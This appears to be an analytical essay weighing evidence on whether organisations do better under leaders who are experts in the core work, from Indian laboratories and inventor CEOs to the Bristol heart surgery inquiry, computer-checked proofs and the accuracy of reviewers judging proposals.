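Choudhury and colleagues report that patents filed abroad rose by 58 per cent and licensing revenue by 75 per cent. These percentages are too low because they are logarithmic estimates read directly as percentages, which is roughly accurate only when the estimates are small. An estimate of 0.75 means that revenue slightly more than doubled. The table gives both the reported and the corrected percentages. Its last four rows come from the records of individual scientists. The h-index combines the number and influence of a scientist's papers, so a scientist with an h-index of 10 has ten papers with at least ten citations each.

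| Outcome | Estimate (standard error) | Reported increase | Converted increase | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patents filed abroad | 0.58 (0.29) | 58% | 79% | 0% to 219% |
| Licensing revenue | 0.75 (0.33) | 75% | 112% | 9% to 310% |
| h-index | 0.160 (0.074) | 16% | 17% | 1% to 36% |
| Articles | 0.111 (0.058) | 11% | 12% | 0% to 25% |
| Co-authors | 0.104 (0.048) | 10% | 11% | 1% to 22% |
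| Citations | 0.220 (0.135) | 22% | 25% | −5% to 63% |

The ranges are very wide. The increase in citations is not statistically significant, and the increases in foreign patents and articles are borderline.

The results also depend on when they are measured. The table shows foreign patents one year after the change of director and licensing revenue two years after, because Choudhury and colleagues reasoned that contracts take longer than patent applications. When they swapped the delays, both estimates fell by about half, to 0.32 for patents and 0.30 for revenue, and neither was significant. For the scientists' records, they chose a two-year delay partly because it gave the most significant results. In a longer series, from 1990 to 2016, the estimated increases in articles and citations were smaller and not significant.

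The data run to 2006, but every laboratory had a new director by 2000. The later years can show how results developed after a change of director, but they include no laboratories without a change to provide a direct comparison.

Some of the new patents may have been for old discoveries. One scientist told Choudhury and colleagues that potential patents had been lying unused in the laboratory and that the change of director released them at once. If so, the laboratories' inventiveness increased less than the figures suggest, but this would support the claim that the old directors had been holding patents back.

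Choudhury and colleagues also report that morale rose by 8.5 per cent. They measured it by counting positive and negative words in the summaries of scientists' papers. The most common "positive" word was "reserve", which probably comes from copyright notices ending in "all rights reserved". They say their results hold when ambiguous words like this one are removed, but the summary of a chemistry paper is still unlikely to reveal much about its author's mood.

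### Were the new directors better scientists?

If the old and new directors were equally good scientists, the study would separate the effect of agreement on aims from the effect of expertise. Choudhury and colleagues write that the two groups did not differ systematically except in patents and foreign travel, but their figures, from the CVs of 61 directors, do not support this claim.

| Average per director | Old directors (9) | New directors (52) | t-statistic of the difference |
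| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publications | 66 | 112 | 8.02 |
| Patents | 7.3 | 8.8 | 0.57 |
| Awards | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.66 |
| Countries visited | 3.7 | 7.3 | 5.45 |
| Age | 52.3 | 49.3 | 2.03 |

The new directors had published 70 per cent more than the old ones, although they were three years younger. The groups did not differ significantly in patents or awards, but with only nine old directors the study could easily have missed a real difference. The study therefore does not hold expertise constant, and someone who believes in expert leadership could argue that the laboratories improved because better scientists took over.

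Publishing more papers does not prove greater ability. Among the chairs of American economics departments, citations predicted improvement but the number of papers did not. Choudhury and colleagues don't give citation counts for the directors or say whether the publication counts stop at the date of appointment. If the counts include later papers, the new directors may have written some of them while in charge.

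Agreement on aims fits the results better than scientific ability does. The largest increases were in foreign patents and licensing revenue, the outcomes Mashelkar had asked for. The number of articles rose much less, and patents filed in India fell by 11 per cent, though that fall was not statistically significant. Directors who were simply better at running research should have raised all four measures.

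Later changes of director also fit this explanation. Results did not improve again when a second new director replaced the first. Both had taken office under the reform, so there was little disagreement left to remove. The earlier gains are therefore unlikely to have come simply from having a new director. But the same pattern would appear if the scientific quality of directors rose with the first change and then stayed the same.

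Foreign experience is a third possible explanation. The new directors had visited twice as many countries as the old ones, and a director with contacts at foreign companies may find it easier to license patents to them. A director could have such contacts without being a better scientist or agreeing with the reform. Comparing laboratories whose old and new directors had similar records of publication and travel would help, but Choudhury and colleagues had details of both directors for only 17 changes of director.

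The study counts directors as agreeing with Mashelkar if they took office after 1994, because he chose them for that agreement, but it did not measure each director's opinions. He does not seem to have chosen friends, since the new director had closer ethnic, educational or professional ties to him than the old one in only two of those 17 changes, and weaker ties in four.

### What agreement on aims can achieve

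The old directors had far more scientific experience than a generalist manager would, and they still blocked the reform. Knowledge of the core work therefore does not guarantee that a leader will pursue what the organisation's owners want. It may even make resistance more likely, because a scientist who has spent decades in a laboratory tends to have firm opinions about its purpose. The Indian study includes no generalist managers, so it cannot test this. The directors' power came from their control of spending, and a manager in the same post who opposed the reform could have used it the same way.

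Whether the reform was an improvement depends partly on whether one shares its aims. Critics in India argued that licensing to multinationals would greatly increase the prices of seeds and medicines. If they were right, the licensing that raised revenue could have harmed farmers and patients, whose welfare the study does not measure. Basic research does not seem to have suffered, since scientists published at least as much as before. Agreement on aims makes a laboratory more likely to pursue the aims of the people above it, which is valuable only if those aims are good.

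Agreement can also come without replacing people. Mashelkar told an interviewer about a scientist who angrily said after one of his speeches that the new policy would corrupt them. Two years later the scientist had a US patent and wanted to know how to charge royalties on it. Mashelkar had an obvious interest in telling this story, but it suggests that success elsewhere can change a sceptic's mind.

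Agreement on aims could also explain some of the apparent benefit of expertise in other organisations. Suppose that a university's governors decide to put research first and appoint a famous scholar who agrees, and research improves. An analyst who measures only the president's citations would attribute the improvement to the scholar's ability, though a less distinguished president with the same priorities might have done nearly as well.

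### Inventors and generalists at the head of companies

Technology companies allow a comparison that laboratories do not, because only some of their chief executives have done technical work. Islam and Zein (2020), in *Inventor CEOs*, found that about a quarter of American high-technology companies had a chief executive who was also an inventor. These companies produced better innovations than others, judged by their patents, especially if the chief executive's own inventions had been influential.

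The improvement was concentrated in the chief executive's own area of technology, where companies filed more patents and more valuable ones. This suggests that the improvement didn't arise merely because innovative companies like to hire inventors, since that wouldn't explain why patents improved most in the fields those inventors knew. But companies may still have chosen inventors to suit their existing plans, as when a company hires a battery inventor because it plans to expand its work on batteries.

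Islam and Zein therefore examined changes of chief executive whose timing seemed unrelated to the company's prospects. They conclude that inventor chief executives cause better innovation because they are better at choosing and carrying out projects close to their own experience. The method has the same limitation as the Indian study, because even if a departure comes at an arbitrary time, the board still chooses the successor.

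Custódio, Ferreira and Matos (2019), in *Do General Managerial Skills Spur Innovation?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that companies produced more patents under chief executives with general managerial skills. Their measure of those skills rises with the number of positions, companies and industries in a person's career. It is also higher for people who have been a chief executive before or have worked at a company with several lines of business.

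The study dealt with selection in two ways. The first looked only at changes during one chief executive's time at one company, which removes the effect of any lasting match between the two. The second used American states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival. These laws affect how easily managers can move, and so how varied their careers become, but managers don't control them. This method works only if the laws have no other effect on innovation at the companies those managers later run.

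The two studies do not conflict, because "generalist" and "inventor" describe different aspects of a career. An engineer with a patent who has led research teams in four industries would count as a generalist for Custódio and colleagues and as an inventor for Islam and Zein. An accountant who has spent thirty years at one company would be neither. Someone with a high score for general skills may have done technical work and may have no training in management. The result therefore does not show that generalist managers do better than experts.

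Islam and Zein attribute their results to inventors' knowledge of their own field. Custódio and colleagues think generalists bring knowledge from outside the company's current technology and can take more risks because they could find work elsewhere if a project failed. A company may therefore gain more from an inventor in its field when it wants to improve a technology it already has, and more from someone with a varied career when it wants to enter a new field.

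Both studies also measure innovation by patents, and a chief executive can have the company file more patents even if it isn't inventing more. This is less of a problem for Islam and Zein, who found that the patents were more valuable as well as more numerous.

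## Credibility with staff and skill at managing

Inventors who run technology companies seem to help most in their own fields, probably because they choose better projects there. University heads gave Goodall other reasons why an expert might lead well, several of which concern how staff react to the leader. A generalist manager can hire advisers who know the work, but it is much harder to gain the respect that staff may feel for someone who has excelled at it.

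### Interviews with 26 university leaders

For the 2009 study of presidents, Goodall interviewed 19 present and former heads of universities and seven deans in Britain and the United States, mostly in 2005 and 2006. They included Derek Bok and Lawrence Summers, who each served as president of Harvard. Goodall promised anonymity and took notes by hand, because leaders might speak less freely if recorded.

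The leaders most often argued that academics accept the authority of someone who has done what they do. One former head said, "You have to know the game; if not you lack credibility." The leaders also argued that scholars understand how research gets done, that they can demand high standards because they have met them, and that appointing a scholar shows everyone that research comes first. In 2012 Goodall added two explanations, that experts create better working conditions and that they take a longer view.

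The interviews are a good source of hypotheses but weak evidence for them, because most of the leaders interviewed were academics arguing that jobs like theirs should go to academics. Only those with traditional academic careers stressed credibility. The leaders from outside academia may not see what they lack, or they may have won over their staff in other ways. Staff decide whether a leader is credible, so their opinion matters more than the leader's, but Goodall did not interview any staff.

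### Testing the six explanations

The table adapts some of Goodall's own predictions and adds results that would count against each explanation.

| Explanation | Would count for it | Would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility with staff | Staff accept the same decision more readily from a distinguished practitioner | Staff cooperate just as well with an outsider |
| Knowledge that informs strategy | Results improve most in the leader's own field | Results improve equally in fields the leader does not know |
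| Setting the standard | The organisation starts to hire better people | The quality of recruits stays the same |
| Signalling priorities | Applications or donations rise as soon as the board announces the appointment | Nothing changes until the leader alters budgets or rules |
| Good working conditions | Staff gain autonomy and lose paperwork | Controls stay the same or grow |
| The long view | Research spending survives a bad year | Experts cut it as readily as generalists do |

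Nobody has tested all six in one organisation, but there is some evidence on each. Fewer doctors left after the Chilean reform, even though many of the new chief executives were not doctors, which counts against the strongest form of the credibility argument. Expertise can also reduce a leader's credibility with specialists from other fields. According to Goodall, the London School of Economics never appoints a director from its own academic staff, because people fear favouritism towards the director's discipline.

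Several of the university heads treated credibility and shared values as almost the same thing. Friebel (2026) studied 1,500 Danish chief executives and found that companies did better under those whose management rested on strong personal values. Friebel tested whether the values were responsible by using changes of chief executive and periods when a chief executive was in hospital. The timing of an illness, like that of a death in office, has little to do with the company's prospects. But people can hold such values without having practised the core work, so the result supports the part of the credibility argument that could also apply to a generalist manager.

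On strategy, Goodall cites Barker and Mueller (2002), who found that companies spent more on research and development under chief executives with advanced degrees in science, while advanced degrees in business or law made no difference. This suggests that experts may have different priorities, but it doesn't show that they spend the money well, and a company that already plans to expand its laboratories may look for a scientist to run it. The concentration of inventors' success in their own technologies is better evidence that knowledge improves strategy. Universities allow a similar test. If a chemist becomes president and the chemistry department improves more than the history department, the president's knowledge is the likelier reason. If both improve equally, credibility or higher standards would explain it better.

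Goodall's evidence on standards comes partly from schools. Baker and Cooper (2005) found that head teachers who had attended more selective universities hired teachers with stronger academic backgrounds. Goodall interprets this as talented people recognising talent, but people also tend to hire those who resemble themselves, which would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether the teachers these heads hired did better than the applicants they turned down.

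Some British vice-chancellors told Goodall that they kept publishing while in office because it set an example and made it harder for staff to complain about their workload. The study of American economics departments gives little support to this idea, since the papers chairs wrote during their terms did not predict improvement.

The Chinese study of university leaders fits signalling, because academics' research moved towards a new leader's field immediately after the appointment. The academics may have been responding to the signal, or they may have expected the leader to control grants and promotions. Signalling should also help with fundraising. Fundraisers told Goodall that noted scholars inspire donors by talking about their work, but in the study of 114 American research universities, presidents with private-sector experience brought in more private money.

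Goodall expects expert leaders to trust their staff with more freedom, and generalist managers to rely on procedures and monitoring because they cannot follow the work. In the NASA study, however, freedom from the supervisor helped scientists most when the supervisor lacked technical skill. The generalists Goodall expects to monitor staff closely may therefore be the leaders who should interfere least. If so, they could avoid much of the damage by leaving specialists alone.

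The argument that expert leaders take a longer view is the weakest. Goodall suggests that people who love the work for its own sake will invest patiently in it, while generalists will look for quick returns, and connects generalists' short horizons with the financial crisis of 2008. City, University of London, where Goodall worked, says that Halifax Bank of Scotland had a chief executive with no banking experience when it nearly collapsed. But by Goodall's own account, Andy Hornby had joined the Halifax in 1999, seven years before he became chief executive, after working for a cement maker and a supermarket chain. One failed bank would prove little anyway without a comparison with banks run by career bankers. The study of chief executives with general managerial skills, who produced more patents and were in a position to take risks, also contradicts the idea that generalists neglect innovation.

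### Competent bosses and satisfied workers

If experts create better working conditions, their staff should be happier. Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017) tested this in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being*, using surveys of employees in many kinds of work. The surveys covered about 6,000 young Americans in 1990 and 1,600 British workers in 2000, with about 27,000 more answers from earlier rounds of the American survey, between 1979 and 1988. In each survey, people reported how satisfied they were with their jobs and gave some information about their supervisors.

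The surveys used different questions about supervisors and had different results. The table compares the satisfaction of workers who gave the most and least favourable answers about their supervisor. Because the surveys measured satisfaction on different scales, the last column converts the gaps to standard deviations. The two bottom rows use the standard deviation from the 1990 survey, which had the same four-point scale.

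| Workers' answer about the supervisor | Gap in satisfaction | In standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rose through the company, founded it or owns it | 0.05 on a 4-point scale | 0.07 |
| Could do the worker's job | 0.4 on a 7-point scale | 0.4 |
| Knows his or her own job well | 0.9 on a 7-point scale | 0.8 |
| Is competent | 0.9 on a 4-point scale | 1.3 |
| Is competent (same worker in the same job over time) | 0.4 on a 4-point scale | 0.5 |

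A gap of more than one standard deviation is very large for a single feature of a job. Artz and colleagues roughly estimate that a worker whose supervisor became one standard deviation less competent would need about 150 per cent more pay to be as satisfied as before.

But workers who are satisfied for other reasons may rate their supervisors more generously. Artz and colleagues partly addressed this by following the same people over time, which removes the effect of a permanently cheerful temperament. They also controlled for whether workers thought their colleagues were friendly, since a passing good mood should improve that answer too. Job satisfaction was still linked to the supervisor's competence after both steps. The link was much smaller among people who stayed in the same job at the same workplace, but still clearly different from zero.

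Neither step rules out the effect of a specific grievance. A worker who is denied a pay rise may become less satisfied and decide that the supervisor is incompetent, while still thinking that colleagues are friendly. The data would look the same if a worse supervisor had taken over.

Artz and colleagues reply that mood cannot easily explain the answers to factual questions, such as whether the supervisor rose through the company. This is a fair point, but that question has by far the smallest gap in the table. It is also a crude measure of expertise, since a supervisor from a rival company may know the work just as well. The smaller gap could therefore mean that generous ratings inflated the larger estimates, or that the factual question measures competence poorly.

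Even if the estimates are right, they do not clearly show that a supervisor's knowledge of the core work matters. In the British survey, the supervisor's knowledge of his or her own job had about five times as strong a link with satisfaction as the ability to do the worker's job, when Artz and colleagues considered both questions together. A supervisor's own job may consist largely of planning, assigning tasks and settling disputes, so someone who has never done the workers' job could still know it well. The American question about competence is just as broad. City, University of London describes all these results as concerning competence "in the core business", which is narrower than the survey questions. It also describes the sample as 35,000 employees, but many Americans were interviewed more than once and are counted each time.

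Artz and colleagues found that workers with competent supervisors were more likely to say they had the chance to do what they do best, which suggests one way good supervisors help. Assigning people to suitable tasks takes some knowledge of the tasks, but it is also a central part of management.

Their theoretical model makes a similar point. A worker chooses an action a and a supervisor an action s, and each benefits from what the other does:

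Worker's net benefit = u(a, s) − c(a)

Supervisor's net benefit = v(a, s) − k(s)

If the supervisor understands little about the work, the supervisor and the worker each do only what benefits them individually. Suppose each could do something that costs them 3 and is worth 2 to each of the two. Neither will do it alone, because it costs more than it returns. If both did it, each would receive 4 at a cost of 3. In the model, an expert supervisor knows enough about the worker's situation to arrange this exchange. Artz and colleagues could not test this with their data. The model requires the supervisor to know what workers want and what their work costs them, which a perceptive manager could learn by asking.

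Later surveys concern specialists more directly. City, University of London's *Global Advances in the Application of ‘Expert Leadership’* reports that academics were more satisfied, and less inclined to leave, when they considered their head of department a distinguished researcher. Surveys of doctors in four countries gave a similar result for managers with strong clinical skills. One of these surveys used objective data on the manager's skill, which avoids relying on staff ratings that may be too generous, but the account gives no estimate of the effect. The managers in all four countries were doctors, so the surveys compare managers with stronger and weaker clinical skills and don't cover managers from other professions.

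### Danish companies and sports teams

Satisfaction surveys do not show whether organisations perform better under expert leaders. Goodall's 2023 book *Credible* cites research on every boss in every Danish company over 18 years. City, University of London describes the research more fully but gives the period as 30 years. Goodall and colleagues matched Danish chief executives' careers to their companies' return on assets (profit as a percentage of what a company owns). Returns were highest under chief executives who had spent decades in the company's own industry, and lower under generalists from other industries and under accountants.

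This could be important evidence because Denmark's records let researchers study a whole economy instead of a list of famous hospitals. But neither account gives the size of the difference, a standard error or the title of a paper. Neither describes how the research dealt with selection, although profitable companies may find it easier to keep and promote their own people.

As City describes it, the research also measures time in an industry, which matters less in Goodall's theory than inherent knowledge of the core work. Evidence on industry experience is also mixed. In a doctoral thesis on thirty years of British listed companies, Pardoe (2025) found only weak links between a chief executive's industry experience and the company's growth or profits.

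Return on assets has a further weakness as a measure of good leadership, because it can rise without a company becoming better at its core work. Acemoglu and colleagues found that it rose by 1.5 percentage points when Danish companies appointed chief executives with business degrees, because employees earned less. The two Danish findings may both be correct, since a business graduate can also have decades of experience in an industry.

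Sports results are public and hard to manipulate. In *Why Do Leaders Matter?* (2011), Goodall, Kahn and Oswald used data on 15,000 American professional basketball games and found that teams won more often, and did better in the playoffs, under coaches who had been outstanding players some twenty years earlier. The link was strongest for former All-Stars, the best players of their day. In a 2015 study covering six decades of Formula One, Goodall and Pogrebna found that teams did better under heads who had started as racing drivers than under former managers, mechanics or engineers. The link was stronger for heads who had spent more years driving competitively.

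Selection could explain some of this. Goodall reports that in English football, former top-division players were more likely to manage top-division clubs, and famous players in other sports may also get to run better teams. The advantage of former drivers over former engineers in motor racing is also odd if technical knowledge is what matters. Engineers and mechanics design and build the car, and a team enters only two cars in each race, so most of its specialists have more in common with a former engineer than with a former driver. Credibility may explain the drivers' advantage better, or perhaps years of competition teach drivers something about winning races that engineers do not learn.

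### Why a star salesperson may manage badly

Sales results are also easy to count, but the best salespeople made worse managers. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, studied salespeople at 131 American companies. The Peter principle is the idea that organisations promote people who are good at their jobs until they reach one they cannot do. According to Fin24's *Why the wrong people often get promoted* (2019), the data covered 38,843 workers, of whom 1,553 (4 per cent) became managers.

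The researchers measured salespeople by the revenue they brought in, and managers by how much their subordinates' sales improved, allowing for demand and each subordinate's usual sales. Naked Capitalism's *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), which reprints the researchers' summary, says that someone who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15 per cent more likely to be promoted in a given month. But both that article and NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018) report that the better new managers had been at selling, the worse their subordinates did.

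The way companies choose managers could produce this result even if being good at selling doesn't make people bad at managing. Suppose that a company scores its staff out of 10 for selling and for managerial promise, and promotes anyone whose scores add up to at least 14. Someone with 9 for selling needs only 5 for promise, while someone with 6 for selling needs 8. The best sellers among the new managers will then tend to have the least promise, even if the two abilities are unrelated across the whole staff. However, Kling's *The Economics of the Peter Principle* quotes the researchers as saying that the negative link remains after they account for selection into promotion, so this may not be the full explanation.

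Companies may have good reasons to promote their stars anyway. In a 2018 working paper, Benson, Li and Shue found that companies passed over other characteristics that better predicted managerial success, at a high cost. This may have been a mistake, or the hope of promotion may have made everyone work harder. Shue told the Global Network for Advanced Management (2018) that companies seem at least partly aware of the problem and weigh its costs against the benefits. Sales is unusual because companies can reward good work with commission, so they have less need than a university or hospital to use promotion as a reward.

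Every manager in the study had worked in sales, so it compares more accomplished practitioners with less accomplished ones, rather than experts with outsiders. Goodall's studies of universities make the same kind of comparison but find the opposite. The difference may be partly due to how people get the job, because many American academics would not see becoming department chair as a reward.

Goodall's 2012 paper also gives reasons why experts might manage badly. People who spend years concentrating on one subject may neglect other kinds of development. They may struggle to see other people's points of view, and success in one field may make them overconfident in others.

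### Managers chosen by lottery

In most of this research, managers are not assigned to teams at random. But in a laboratory experiment for *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) put each manager in charge of several randomly chosen teams. They used the members' individual skills to predict how much each team would produce. A good manager's teams consistently did better than predicted. For example, if a manager's teams were predicted to score 20, 24 and 22 but scored 23, 26 and 26, the average gain of 3 points is due to the manager, apart from luck. The method resembles following chief executives from job to job, except that managers in the experiment cannot choose teams that are about to improve.

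The managers in the experiment assigned tasks, monitored progress and kept people motivated (Lagua 2024, *Finding a good manager*). In *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, the experiment's 2024 working paper, a good manager had about twice as much effect on a team's results as a good worker.

The best predictor of a good manager was economic decision-making skill, the ability to put limited resources where they will do the most good. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, also helped. Gender, age and ethnicity did not predict success. People who nominated themselves to manage did worse than managers chosen by lottery, partly because they were overconfident, especially about their social skills. *How do you identify a good manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2026), the version accepted by the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, reports the same main results.

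This experiment is strong evidence that managing is a separate skill and that wanting to manage is a poor sign of having it. It is much weaker evidence about expertise. Laboratory tasks have to be quick to learn, so the managers could understand what their teams were doing. The experiment does not show whether a clever organiser could run a team of surgeons or physicists whose work the organiser could not understand.

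Experience as a manager is different from skill at managing, so it also does not follow that boards should choose people with long managerial experience. Hamori (2015) found that companies did worse financially after appointing someone who had already been a chief executive elsewhere. Troubled companies may be especially likely to want an experienced leader, which could explain the result. The finding still contrasts with the German survey of professors, who gave much better grades to rectors who had already led a university.

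### When expertise is necessary, helpful or irrelevant

The two groups of studies conflict only if every leader's job is the same. A job may consist mostly of judging specialists' work, such as choosing whom to hire and which projects to stop, or mostly of organising people. If w is the share of the job that consists of judging work, a simple model is

performance = w × skill at judging + (1 − w) × skill at organising

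Suppose an eminent surgeon scores 9 for judging medical work and 4 for organising, and a trained manager scores 3 and 8. If judging takes up a share w of the job and organising takes up the rest, the surgeon's performance is 4 + 5w and the manager's is 8 − 5w. They are equal when w is 0.4, so the surgeon is the better choice if judging takes up more than 40 per cent of the job. If it takes up almost none, medical expertise makes little difference to performance.

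In this model, expertise can help but is never necessary, because enough organising skill makes up for a lack of it. In some jobs, though, a leader may perform only as well as the weaker of their two skills allows. The surgeon would then score 4 and the manager 3, and a hybrid leader with 6 for each skill would outperform both. Goodall's formula for expert leadership doesn't specify which kind of model is right.

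Whether expert leaders do better seems to depend partly on how close the leader is to the work. In Chile, trained hospital chief executives without medical degrees did about as well as trained doctors, perhaps because a chief executive can rely on senior doctors to judge medical care. A laboratory supervisor has nobody to delegate technical judgement to, and technical skill mattered in most of the studies of research teams. Heads of university departments are somewhere in between. They hire people in their own discipline, and recruitment seems to be among their most important tasks.

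Research on chief executives also supports the idea that leaders need to suit the job. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* distinguishes chief executives who hold high-level meetings across several functions from those who meet one-on-one with people in core functions. Companies that hired the first type did better on average, though a new chief executive took about three years to make a difference. The estimates suggest that neither type was better for every company, and that the gap arose because some companies had the wrong type for their needs.

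Basketball does not fit this account so easily. Anyone can read the score of a basketball game or a salesperson's monthly revenue, but former stars seem to make better coaches and worse sales managers. Judging a team's work evidently takes more than knowing its results. A coach also has to see why a play failed and which young player will improve, while a sales manager may spend more time assigning customers and keeping people motivated. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured how coaches and sales managers spend their time, and it would be easy to invent a similar explanation for almost any pair of results.

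An experiment could test this properly. Artz and colleagues call for trials that randomly assign leaders to teams, and Weidmann and colleagues have shown how to run them. Researchers could assign managers who know the work and others who do not, matched for skill at organising, to teams whose tasks vary in difficulty. If the idea is right, experts should have little advantage where anyone can check the answer, and a larger one where telling good work from bad takes more training.

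## Judging work that one could not do oneself

Leaders often have to judge specialist work they could not do themselves. They can look at outcomes, such as how many patients die. They can use a mechanical check, such as a computer program that verifies a mathematical proof. Or they can rely on expert opinion, for instance about whether a research direction is worth pursuing.

Of the ways to judge specialist work, only expert opinion clearly requires the judge to be an expert. Anyone can compare two death rates, and Muñoz and Otero used such comparisons to assess Chilean chief executives without watching them work. Specialists may have to design the measure or write the program that checks the work, but a leader can then use the result without understanding everything behind it.

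| Way of judging | What the judge has to understand | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes | How to compare results fairly | Some patients are sicker than others, numbers are small, or results come too late |
| Mechanical check | What the program has checked | The program checks something other than the intended question |
| Expert opinion | The field itself | Experts are biased or disagree with each other |

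### Deaths after heart surgery in Bristol

A chief executive with medical training at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, a hospital in south-west England, ignored warnings about outcomes that a layperson could have understood. In five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, babies under one who had open-heart surgery there died at roughly double the rate elsewhere in England, according to the *Final Report* of the BRI Inquiry, a public inquiry that ended in 2001. From 1991 to 1995, between 30 and 35 more babies died there than at a typical English unit.

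John Roylance, who ran the hospital, had joined it as a consultant radiologist in 1964 and moved into general management twenty years later, according to The Independent's *Bristol heart inquiry*. In July 1990 another doctor, Stephen Bolsin, wrote to him that the unit had one of the worst records in the country. Roylance refused to pursue the matter. He told the BRI Inquiry that only clinicians could identify defects in other clinicians' performance, and that it was impossible for managers to interfere.

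The hospital had information about its results. Its heart specialists recorded deaths, sent figures to a national register every year and received national results in return. By 1990 at the latest, they had data showing that they were doing worse than other centres. Bolsin and a colleague finished their own comparison with national averages in early 1993. The hospital did not formally stop the operations until 1995.

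Comparing death rates takes some care. Some of the clinicians argued that Bristol treated sicker children, but the inquiry's experts found that this could not account for the difference. Small numbers were also a problem, because the figures for 1990 happened to be good and falsely reassured the surgeons. If a unit operates on 50 babies a year and 20 per cent die, twice the normal rate, it will average ten deaths a year but have seven or fewer in about one year in five. A unit of the same size with the normal rate will average five deaths and have seven or more about as often. Seven deaths in a single year is therefore weak evidence either way. Over five years the totals would average 50 and 25, and chance would rarely make the two units look alike.

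This case is hard to reconcile with the theory of expert leadership, because Roylance was a doctor and still did not act on the figures. But a manager from outside medicine might have deferred to the surgeons even more readily, so the case doesn't show that a generalist would have done better. Roylance was a radiologist, not a heart surgeon, so he too had to rely on colleagues' opinions, and his medical director was one of the surgeons whose results were in question. Outcome data would have been especially useful because they did not depend on what the surgeons thought of their own work.

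### Computer-checked proofs and answer keys

Mathematicians can check proofs in a way that requires much less trust in people. Lean, a computer system introduced in 2013, lets them write a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program at its core accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in his talk *Lean* (2026) that other people can export the proof and check it independently. Such checking addresses what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck", which arises because no mathematician can personally verify every result.

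Someone who relies on a checked proof doesn't need to trust its author either. De Moura gives the example of two mathematicians, Alexeev and Mixon, who resolved a problem that carried a $1,000 prize and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. ChatGPT can make mistakes, but Lean would have rejected a proof that contained any.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended question. A mathematician who wants a theorem about every prime number but accidentally leaves out 2 will get a valid proof of a weaker theorem. Spotting the omission takes some expertise, though usually far less than following the whole proof. Lean also can't check whether a theorem was worth proving.

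AI companies have begun to publish proofs that a computer can check alongside their results. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that each of the solutions OpenAI announced in August 2026 came with a proof in Lean. When a result comes without such a proof, readers have to follow the argument themselves or trust someone who has.

In physics, people who cannot judge a calculation themselves often compare it with an expert's answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with numerical answers that would be hard to guess. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for less than $3 each on average.

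At first, Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer turned out to be right every time. The experts found these errors because Astra's conflicting answers prompted them to look again. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, its answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have had a reason to check it.

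Older physics tests contain many more errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed a 202-question test on which an AI system had failed 98 questions. They attributed 86 of the failures to errors in the test, four to the grading and only eight to the AI. Without the faulty questions, the average score of one OpenAI model rose from 47 to 79 per cent. Another test had errors in 30 of its 50 expert-written questions. When answer keys are this unreliable, a low score may mean only that the AI's answers differ from those of the people who wrote the key.

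An answer key also cannot show whether a problem was worth solving. Chandra and colleagues think human experts still have to choose the problems. In their experience, AI systems asked for new problems concentrate on details that physicists might find uninteresting, and are not good at switching to a simpler problem when the original proves too hard. Chandra and colleagues could not measure this and acknowledge that other researchers may have had different experiences.

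### How accurate a judge of proposals has to be

Whether a research proposal is good is usually a matter of opinion until someone has done the research. If good proposals are rare, even a fairly accurate judge will approve mostly bad ones. For example, if 100 of 1,000 proposals are good and a judge is equally likely to be right about good and bad ones, the judge must be right more than 90% of the time for most of the approved proposals to be good.

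| How often the judge is right | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that are good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (guessing) | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| 80% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 95% | 95 | 45 | 68% |

A judge who is right 80 per cent of the time approves most of the good proposals but also a fifth of the bad ones, and there are so many bad ones that this fifth outnumbers the good. Raising accuracy to 95 per cent more than doubles the share of approved proposals that are good. If half of all proposals were good, the same improvement would raise that share only from 80 to 95 per cent.

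A leader who can't find anyone who is right 95 per cent of the time could ask two people who are each right 80 per cent of the time, and fund only what both approve. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will approve 64 of the 100 good proposals and 36 of the 900 bad ones, so 64 per cent of what they approve will be good, but the leader will lose the other 36 good proposals. If they always make the same mistakes, the second judge adds nothing.

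Experts often disagree. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. This is still better than chance, because if both committees had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, each would have rejected three quarters of the other's choices.

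Experts seem better at recognising bad work than at ranking good work. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, Casadevall and colleagues found that panels reviewing grants for American health research could distinguish proposals in the top fifth from those in the bottom half. But within the top fifth, the panels' rankings poorly predicted which projects would become the most cited. Panels are therefore less accurate when proposals are closer in quality.

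### Reviewers who know the field well

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) studied reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Reviewers were better informed about the quality of projects in their own area, but also more biased. An earlier draft (Li, 2013, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*) specifies that they were biased in favour of those projects. The benefits of expertise were at least as large as the harm from bias, so replacing these reviewers with more impartial ones might lead to worse decisions.

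In the proposal example, if an outsider is right 80 per cent of the time, 31 per cent of the proposals the outsider approves are good. Suppose a specialist approves 95 of the 100 good proposals but, out of loyalty to the field, also approves 15 per cent of the bad ones. Then 41 per cent of the specialist's choices are good, so expertise outweighs bias. If the specialist approves 25 per cent of the bad proposals, the share falls to 30 per cent, slightly below the outsider's.

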